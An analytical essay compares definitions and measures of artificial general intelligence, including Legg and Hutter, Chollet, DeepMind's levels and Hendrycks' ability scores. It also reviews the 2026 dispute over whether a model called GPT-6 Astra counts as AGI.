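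Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI in the early 2000s and dropped the comparison with the brain. Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, so human abilities determined only which tasks counted. Goertzel went further and wrote that AGI "is not intrinsically tied to any particular characteristics of human beings". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes this remark. It also quotes Goertzel's explanation that researchers mostly discuss human-level AGI anyway because a concrete target makes systems easier to evaluate and compare.

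Some later definitions are much stricter. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, under which an AGI must perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. No person could meet that standard, so it works better as a definition of superintelligence.

### Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments

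In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and programs. Memory and arithmetic had once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence but had become trivial for machines, so Legg and Hutter also wanted to base the measure on principles that new technology was unlikely to overturn.

They imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and pays out if the agent has guessed the number of heads. The best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. An agent's intelligence is then

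Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is therefore between 0 and 1.
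- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.
- Υ(π) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, a principle known as Occam's razor. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

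*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations may be a good habit for an agent, but it doesn't follow that simple environments matter most. A simulation of a hospital would need a far longer program than one of noughts and crosses, so the formula gives running a hospital almost no weight.

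Under this measure, Deep Blue does worse than a basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The basic program scores a little in almost every environment, while Deep Blue scores only in chess, which has a small weight. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans might score no better than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. A low human score would show that the measure isn't biased towards humans, but it could also mean that the measure doesn't capture what people mean by intelligence.

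Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because that requires K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. One can't rule out every shorter program by running it, since some programs never stop and no general method can identify all of those. Finding a 500-bit program therefore proves only that K(μ) is at most 500. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value as computation increases but are never guaranteed to reach it. A practical test would have to use a sample of environments.

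The weights also depend on the choice of computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, because a program's length varies with the computer it runs on. Switching to another machine adds at most the length of a program that translates between the two. Because the weights are powers of two, even a 20-bit difference in length can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

In an extreme case, someone could pick a reference machine on which a single bit describes chess. Chess would then have a weight of one half, and all other environments together would have at most the other half. If Deep Blue nearly always won, it would score close to 0.5 from chess alone. An agent unable to play chess would score at most 0.5, even if it were perfect at everything else.

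Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence "in no way anthropocentric", but they admit that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but know of no elegant way to single out one machine. Although the formula contains nothing human, people have to choose the machine, and they could easily choose one on which the tasks they care about have short descriptions and therefore get more weight.

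### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet thinks that measuring skill alone is a mistake. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" any level of skill at a given task by adding enough training data or built-in knowledge, so the skill tells us little about what else the system could learn. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. In outline, a system's intelligence over some range of tasks is the average of

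(skill reached × how far the task goes beyond what the system was prepared for) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience).

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 1,000 games and the other after a million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but the faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. AlphaGo's training would also count heavily against it, because it needed far more practice games than Lee Sedol could have played in a lifetime. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet bases the full definition on the lengths of programs, so it can't be computed exactly either.

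Chollet uses this definition to give an unusual explanation of the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program may instead owe its skill to the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet therefore thinks people who complain about moved goalposts are the ones being anthropocentric, because they assume chess skill means the same thing in a machine as in a person.

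Chollet's argument is convincing for Deep Blue, whose engineers supplied most of its chess knowledge. It is less clearly right for a language model that learns an unfamiliar task from a few examples. The argument also applies to Chollet's own ARC puzzles, because developers can make a system skilled at them by training it on enough similar puzzles.

Chollet says that he wants to measure "human-like general intelligence", and he designed ARC to require only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects and numbers. He did this to make comparisons fair, since comparing learning speed means little if one side starts with more relevant knowledge. But the choice favours learners that start with the same kind of knowledge as humans.

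Chollet's formula counts the innate knowledge that evolution gave humans, but not the hundreds of millions of years it took to produce. Researchers could treat a language model's initial training the same way, as the source of its built-in knowledge, or they could count every word of it as experience. The first approach would make the model look like a much more efficient learner.

### Levels of AGI and OpenAI's economic definition

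The *Levels of AGI* framework from Google DeepMind requires a system to have metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not consciousness, a body or human-like thinking. Being able to do a job is enough, even if the law prevents anyone from using the system for it. Under the framework, tests should consist of tasks that people value, whether or not anyone pays for them.

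| Level | Performance required on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Morris and colleagues define every level of AGI by comparison with human performance, without considering how human-like a system is. From "Competent" upwards, the comparison is only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate people. If the tasks include law, programming and translation, hardly anyone is as good as the median skilled adult at most of them. A system would then need to be far more versatile than an ordinary person to count as "Competent AGI", the level that Morris and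 colleagues say best matches many earlier definitions.

The framework doesn't list the tasks, and Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reports the criticism that the framework treats generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead propose five levels of generality, which would help with systems that do much more than play chess but can't do most cognitive tasks.

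Under the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, a system must outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition later mattered in contracts as well as in research. It does not depend on how a system works, and people already measure economic value. Morris and colleagues object that it may leave out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence, and that a system has to be in use before it produces any value.

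*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, adds that a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions. This is a good argument against defining AGI by profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered doing with a threshold of $100 billion. It is not an argument against the definition in OpenAI's charter, because an iPhone does not outperform humans at most work.

A more serious problem is that the economic value of work changes. People once earned a living by doing long calculations by hand, but calculation stopped being valuable human work when machines could do it cheaply. If the list of valuable work is updated each time this happens, it will increasingly consist of work that machines still cannot do, and a machine might never outperform humans at most of it. The economic definition could then produce an AI effect without anyone changing their mind about intelligence.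 Fixing the list of jobs and their value at a stated date would prevent this.

### Abilities borrowed from psychology

Since nobody can test a system on every task, some researchers test a smaller number of broad abilities. *AI Evaluation* describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, which researchers infer from performance on many tasks. Researchers hope that a few well-chosen abilities will predict how a system does on untested tasks.

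The ten abilities in DeepMind's newer framework include memory, reasoning, learning, metacognition, problem solving, generation (producing speech, text or actions) and executive functions such as planning. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on unpublished tasks for each ability, giving the same tasks to a large sample of adults, and reporting the percentage of adults the system beats. They have not yet scored any system, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are largely missing.

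Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten abilities would match at least half of the sample. This understates how demanding the condition is. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all ten. People who do well at one ability tend to do well at others, so the true share is higher, but it must be well below half. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still have better scores overall than most people.

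They also argue that researchers should test the whole system rather than strictly separate a model from its tools. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example, which Constantin (2026) emphasises in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

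Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and count a total of 100 as AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
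| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have published scores for any later model, and the 57% score is probably well out of date as a guide to late-2026 models.

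This definition builds in more human-likeness than any of the others, and some of it is hard to justify as part of general intelligence. Three of the 100 points are for voice, and to earn them a system must produce speech that sounds "natural and not robotic". Speed counts for as much as reasoning, and its tests include drawing circles with a mouse. The list could also easily omit abilities that nearly every adult has to the same degree but a machine might lack, because psychologists found the listed abilities by studying how people differ.

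Hendrycks and colleagues also discount some workarounds for a model's weaknesses, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a huge document at the start of each session. Rejecting this only because people don't do it would be mechanistic chauvinism, but Hendrycks and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down on work that takes days or weeks. Researchers can test that claim by giving models with and without lasting memory the same long jobs.

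The definition's main strength is that it is hard to adjust after seeing a system's results. Aguilera Briones rates it highly on this point because psychologists had settled the ten areas in advance, and nobody can drop one without declaring a revision. The weights and specific tests are newer choices, made for AI.

The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a college degree. Without scores from real adults, we can't tell how far GPT-5's 57% was below an ordinary graduate's score.

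### Combining the scores

Weighting the ten abilities equally had little effect on GPT-5's score, much less than the method of averaging. Leaving out any one ability and averaging the rest gives a score between 52% and 63%.

Suppose system A scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four abilities, and system B scores 65 on each. The arithmetic mean is 70 for A and 65 for B. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the scores, is also 65 for B but only about 52 for A, because A's one low score sharply reduces the product. If the scores are percentiles among the relevant group of humans, the DeepMind frameworks also differ from each other in how they rate the two systems.

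| Method | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 65 | A |
| Geometric mean | about 52 | 65 | B |
| Lowest score | 10 | 65 | B |
| *Levels of AGI* | Expert | Competent | A |
| Profile from Burnell and colleagues | Below the median on one ability | Above the median on all four | B |

A qualifies as "Expert" because the framework requires performance at the 90th percentile on most tasks, not all. But if A's weak ability were learning new skills, A might not count as general at all.

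The right mean depends on the purpose. Suppose the scores are chances of success. If each job requires one of the four abilities, and all are equally common, A succeeds at 70% of jobs and B at 65%. If every job requires all four, and the chances are independent, A succeeds at about 7% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and B at about 18%. An employer who can give A only the jobs that suit it should prefer A, but one who needs a single system to handle whole projects should prefer B.

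Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires balance across abilities, and that the arithmetic mean hides serious weaknesses. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so their geometric means would be zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. This figure depends heavily on the replacement value, since using 1% instead gives about 39%.

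Fourati's preferred score averages over a range of means, from one that lets strengths fully offset weaknesses to one that penalizes weaknesses more than the geometric mean does. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. He supports the measure by noting that these figures are close to the models' scores on some hard reasoning tests, but he compares each model with a different test, and two near matches could easily be a coincidence.

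His case for balance rests mostly on evidence about people, whose abilities tend to rise and fall together and who often struggle in life if one ability is severely impaired. A machine might cope with the same gap by handing part of the work to another program. Giving it the work would show whether it can, so the human evidence is a poor reason to build a penalty for imbalance into the score.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full capability profile along with the total score.

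### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the problem is more fundamental than which average to use. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across many goals and environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but they draw the opposite conclusion about measuring it. There are extremely many possible goals and environments, and no uniquely right way to divide them into kinds or decide how much each kind matters. Someone could build a model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give a very different number.

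Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that taking humans as the standard does not solve this, because it favours the tasks our species happens to be good at. Humans learn language easily but are poor at abstract logic, slow at arithmetic and can hold very little in mind at once. We can't detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and most of our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. They also ask why apes, which presumably have general intelligence too, are not the standard.

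Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of typical humans. Because AI systems are built so differently from us, we should expect them to have different blind spots, and even a very capable system will sometimes fail at a task that looks obvious. An image classifier, for example, may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions, which might seem just as ridiculous to a being immune to them, but we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally cautious about treating a success, such as a high score on an IQ test, as evidence that an AI system has general intelligence.

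This argument is strong against critics who dismiss a system because of one silly mistake, especially if they searched thousands of inputs to find it. It is a much weaker defense of a system that often fails on ordinary inputs, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that such errors prove little "on their own". Their prediction also conflicts with Chollet's rule for when AGI will have arrived. If they are right, a system could have outstanding general intelligence and never satisfy the rule, because it would always fail at some tasks people find easy.

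Some comparisons are possible without a single scale. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, so its overall score is higher whatever positive weights we choose. Similarly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. The weights matter when each side is better at something, as in the comparison of A with B. Comparisons between people and current AI systems are usually of this kind, so the claim that a system is "62% of the way to human intelligence" would mean little without the weights.

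One can reply that a human yardstick is useful because society is built around human abilities. Jobs, offices, forms, roads and courts are designed for people who can do roughly what most adults can do. Anyone who wants to know what work an AI system could take over, or how much supervision it would need, has good reason to give those tasks more weight than echolocation. Burnell and colleagues come close to this argument when they say that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten abilities will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They add that researchers still need to demonstrate these links.

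This reply answers the charge that the human standard is arbitrary, but only for a particular purpose. It justifies testing systems on human tasks, but not requiring them to use human methods or have a human pattern of strengths. It also becomes weaker as people redesign the world for machines. For example, a system that exchanges data directly with a shop's computers can place an order without being able to read the shop's website.

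Measuring AI against humans can also draw attention away from systems with a few dangerous strengths. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen or launch cyberattacks on power grids could arrive before AGI.

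## The arguments over whether general intelligence has arrived

Some researchers have declared that general intelligence is here, although there is no agreed score for it. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared that year's language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected later AI to improve on the 2023 models in the same way.

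The comparison with computers works only if general intelligence has a clear threshold, as general-purpose computing does. A machine that can carry out a few basic kinds of instruction can run any program, given enough time and memory. Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that Turing had a clear idea of universality in computation but might not have applied it to intelligence. Nobody has found a similar threshold for intelligence, so the claim that general intelligence has arrived needs evidence about how much AI systems can do.

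### Judging machines as we judge people

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks tried to supply that evidence in a comment in Nature. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then reject four demands that people often add to it: perfection, mastery of every subject, resemblance to the human mind, and superintelligence. No individual human is perfect, superintelligent or a master of every subject. This leaves two requirements, breadth (ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each area).

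They judge whether a machine has enough of both in the way we judge other people. We don't look inside someone's head to check that they understand. We listen to them, watch them solve problems and become more confident as the evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson describes three tiers of such evidence in her article for the University of California:

| Tier | Evidence | Did models meet it in February 2026? |
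|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | No, but few humans do either |

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models are generally intelligent if individual people are. They also note that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for language models.

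We do ask machines for direct evidence of abilities that we take for granted in people, but there is a good reason for the difference. As with Raven's matrices, we can infer more from a person's success than from a machine's, because people who succeed usually have the other abilities too. Asking for the evidence is therefore not a double standard, although it may well turn out to favour the machine.

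A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complained that Chen and colleagues set a low standard when it suits them. The commenter objected that they excuse a model for being worse than number theorists at number theory because no human has mastered every discipline, even though the model has far more data, memory and energy than any human. The commenter likened this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. Resources matter for how efficient a system is, but a person with an unusually good memory does not need a higher score to count as intelligent, and it is hard to see why a machine should.

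### Bodies, goals, errors and slow learning

Chen and colleagues briefly answer several objections. They regard the demand for a body as an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They say we would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio.

Daniel Story's objection that some human tasks involve movement identifies a real tension in this reply, since Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do. By that definition, Story says, the radio alien might be intelligent but would not have AGI. Chen and colleagues could answer that their definition covers only "almost all" tasks, and only cognitive ones, so a system can fail at some and still qualify. This is a fair answer, but someone still has to decide which tasks are cognitive. Working out how to get a sofa round a corner seems to be one, and a chatbot's inability to lift the sofa is not a good enough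 reason to exclude it.

Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks those who allege bias misunderstand why many researchers ask for a body. These researchers believe general intelligence requires feedback from an environment and the ability to adapt to it, and many of them would call some molluscs intelligent. This version of the demand is testable, and later results have met much of it. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a player must learn from the consequences of its own moves, and GPT-6 Astra did this well without a body.

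Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, made the related point that judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons but give only legal ones in their written opinions. A model trained on the opinions therefore decides cases more like a law student than like a judge. Leiter is probably right that the unwritten reasons are hard to learn from text. But a commenter replied that this is ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, and the example supports the reply, since nobody denies that law students have general intelligence.

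Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted. They compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Conner wants far more argument on this point, and suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. A commenter on Leiter Reports defends this requirement on the grounds that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so something has to work out what is worth doing. The commenter argues that if the user always does this, the general intelligence belongs to the user.

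The objection conflates two kinds of goal. The first is a step towards an end somebody else has set, such as finding a key to open a door. Current models plainly form goals of this kind, and in ARC-AGI-3 the player is not even told what counts as winning. The second is an ultimate end of one's own. An employee who gets every assignment from a manager and handles each one resourcefully does not seem less intelligent for it. Another commenter suggested that models lack independent ends because companies don't want their products to develop unpredictable goals, and cited research on agents that invent their own.

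Chen and colleagues reply that hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, is becoming rarer and that humans also have false memories and cognitive biases. Elisa Freschi objected that the word "hallucination" misleads, because a model that picks the wrong statistical association can make mistakes no human would make. Strange errors alone prove little, for the reasons Chilson and Schwitzgebel gave. A commenter called nikolasdi made a better objection, that a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. A philosophy professor answering difficult questions, by contrast, can usually say where the answers are likely to be wrong, and we could check this against the actual errors.

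Researchers can test whether models, too, can tell when they are guessing, so the question need not remain a matter of opinion. If a system can't tell, somebody has to check all its work, and it will do badly at long tasks where early errors spoil later steps. The relevant comparison is how well humans and models detect their own errors, so replying that humans also err doesn't address the problem.

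Children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good as one who reached the same standard in a year. Freschi thinks the difference is too large for this comparison, and that it shows a baby recognises patterns while a model learns through sheer quantity.

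The chess example works for skills that a system already has, but not for new tasks, where a slow learner is worse off by definition. The relevant speed for new tasks is how quickly the finished model learns something unfamiliar, not how much text it took to build. The objection has become much weaker on this measure, because Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did in ARC-AGI-3. However, the model does not retain what it learns there. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the business consultancy Forrester, observes that "the learning dies with the run".

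### Whether the method counts against the machine

Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. His look-up table, which stores an answer for every possible conversation, shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He argues that we understand intelligence from our own case, and should attribute it to others when we have reason to think they are doing something similar. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple is real, but should look harder after learning that people have been making convincing imitations. For the same reason, Maudlin would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon alien that had evolved than to a computer that engineers built to behave like us.

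Maudlin is right that a machine's origin is relevant evidence, and it justifies asking for more tests than we would ask of a person. But when another commenter asked whether a machine could ever perform well enough to convince him, Maudlin said no. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being bigger than the visible universe, as a lookup table would have to be.

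That remark assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The size of the table matters more than Maudlin allows. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ possible strings of 50 words, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model that gives sensible answers to new messages can't have stored an answer to every possible message, so it must contain methods that work for cases it has never seen. Looking inside the model can help show whether those methods are shallow or unreliable, as they may be, but the example of the table gives no reason to think they are.

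In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, so we have no explanation that competes with intelligence. We do know how language models work, because people designed them to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism already sufficiently explains their behaviour. Establishing AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain.

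No computer could meet that condition, since everything a computer does results from its mechanism. People might fail it too if neuroscientists worked out exactly how brains produce behaviour. We would then have a complete explanation that did not mention intelligence, but we would not conclude that nobody had been intelligent. McDermott's point about Deep Blue applies here, because any explanation of intelligence will consist of steps that are not themselves intelligent.

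Knowing what a model was trained to do also explains less than Vannacci suggests. "It predicts the next word" does not explain why a model solves one problem and fails another. Bergen says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful". *Understanding Large Language Models* (H. Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares training to evolution, whose objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, yet it produced minds that can do much else. The next-word description is also out of date. A commenter on Leiter Reports who studies how these models work notes that developers now also train them by rewarding correct answers to large numbers of problems.

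Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, considers the argument from behaviour circular. Engineers built language models to produce text that resembles a thinking person's, so the resemblance is evidence only that the engineers succeeded. Salvaggio thinks passing the bar exam shows only that a model behaves as if it knows the law.

This objection is strong against the first tier of evidence, because judges in Turing tests go mainly by style, and developers can train a model to imitate that. The objection is much weaker against the second tier, because writing that resembles a proof does not necessarily prove anything. Salvaggio partly accepts this, saying that code either runs or does not, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

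### Whether the standard had dropped

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus accuse others of moving the goalposts for AGI, a charge usually made against critics of AI. They replied to Chen and colleagues in a letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on Marcus's website. In the longer version, they say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, as in the work of Legg, Hutter and Goertzel. They think others have since weakened it to mean high scores on benchmarks, which developers can train for.

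This account of the history is only half right, because Legg also described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, much like the definition in the Nature comment. But the critics have a good point about the evidence. Olympiads and doctoral-level exams cover many subjects, but nearly all of them pose clear questions with checkable answers. They test breadth of subject matter much better than they test how a system performs when its situation changes or nobody has stated the problem. The study by Gu and colleagues illustrates the difference with medical models that answered questions without the necessary scans.

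Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also argue that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the birds could do it with photographs they had not seen before. This did not show that pigeons could reason abstractly. But we would find out whether they can by giving them more tasks and studying their behaviour. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the standard these critics want to restore, because Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on how well an agent performs, not on how it does so.

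*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes a similar argument without relying on history. It lists structural requirements for general intelligence and says that higher benchmark scores don't show that models meet them, because the available benchmarks don't test every requirement. That is a reason to build better tests, but it leaves open whether the models would pass them.

Some critics think the question has no single answer. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so a model might have it in one sense and lack it in another. This view fits the uneven scores that models get on separate abilities. Chen and colleagues can accept most of it, since they also say that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but it makes their main claim less informative than a capability profile.

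### Commercial motives and diverging definitions

In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025) reject the concept of AGI altogether. They argue that its definitions vary in ways that mostly suit the people trying to build it. They cite OpenAI's economic definition, its profit threshold with Microsoft, and a statement by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he has no short definition. In their view, the term is meant to inspire awe, as "AI" did before marketers overused it. They say it also suggests that a program good at one thing, predicting words, could take over important social and scientific work.

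A company's commercial interest in AGI is a good reason to be suspicious when it announces AGI, but it isn't evidence about whether a system has general intelligence. A definition chosen for selfish reasons may still be reasonable, and Goertzel and Legg were using the term long before anyone could sell such a system. Hanna and Bender's description of chatbots as good at one thing also confuses the training task with the abilities that result from it. Commercial interests can raise the standard as well as lower it. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries because those would be profitable, although no employee offers all three.

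Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has pointed out that definitions would diverge as AI gets closer to the target even if nobody were biased. People driving from Edinburgh to London can agree on the route for hours without settling whether "London" means the financial district, Trafalgar Square or the ring road. They start to disagree near the end, though none of them has changed their mind. Similarly, a language model from 2019 met no serious definition of AGI, so it hardly mattered which one people had in mind. By 2025, the six families of definition that Aguilera Briones compared led to different verdicts.

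Irving's point probably explains much of what looks like moving goalposts. But it applies only when people reach different verdicts because each keeps to their own definition, so it doesn't excuse anyone who drops a definition after a machine has met it. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of what people said beforehand, and a few such records existed by September 2026.

### "AGI has arrived": September 2026

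OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might look back on the model's release as the moment AGI was created, and stressed how quickly the model could fill in forms and work through spreadsheets on a user's computer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he went further, saying he personally thought "we're there".

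A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such announcement of the year. Because Huang had already said the same about weaker systems, his announcement gives little information about Astra.

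Brockman had emphasised Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said that Astra represented meaningful progress towards generalisation and that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model it had ever tested, in a quotation that OpenAI used in its launch post. The two statements are compatible because ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games, which is only part of general intelligence. OpenAI later revised five of the figures it had published at the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

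Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but he was asking whether Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, which is stricter than "almost all". Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant when it described AGI as "generally smarter than humans", and with what tools and memory. She did not believe that Astra was AGI, on the grounds that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. If so, the claim is unclear, which counts against a confident "no" as much as against a confident "yes". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an irrelevant one for marketing.

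The AGI Society, which is linked to the main academic conference on the subject, made the most systematic attempt to check the claims. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, test or threshold, so it compares Astra with tests that other people had proposed. They include Turing's imitation game, Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires a machine to be able to do ordinary paid jobs, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

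Nobody had given Astra the imitation game, so the comparison had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. On newer benchmarks, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Several proposed dimensions of general intelligence had no direct result. This evidence supports neither Huang's certainty nor a flat denial. The missing results are in some ways more useful than the scores because they show which tests someone should run next.

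Marcus had proposed one of the tests with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to this list when he answered Huang, so he did not invent the criterion for that reply. But the tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. A candidate can skip only two tasks, so it has to manage at least one of those three, which nearly every human would fail to do. Failing the test would therefore show little about whether a candidate has general intelligence, although passing would be impressive evidence that it does.

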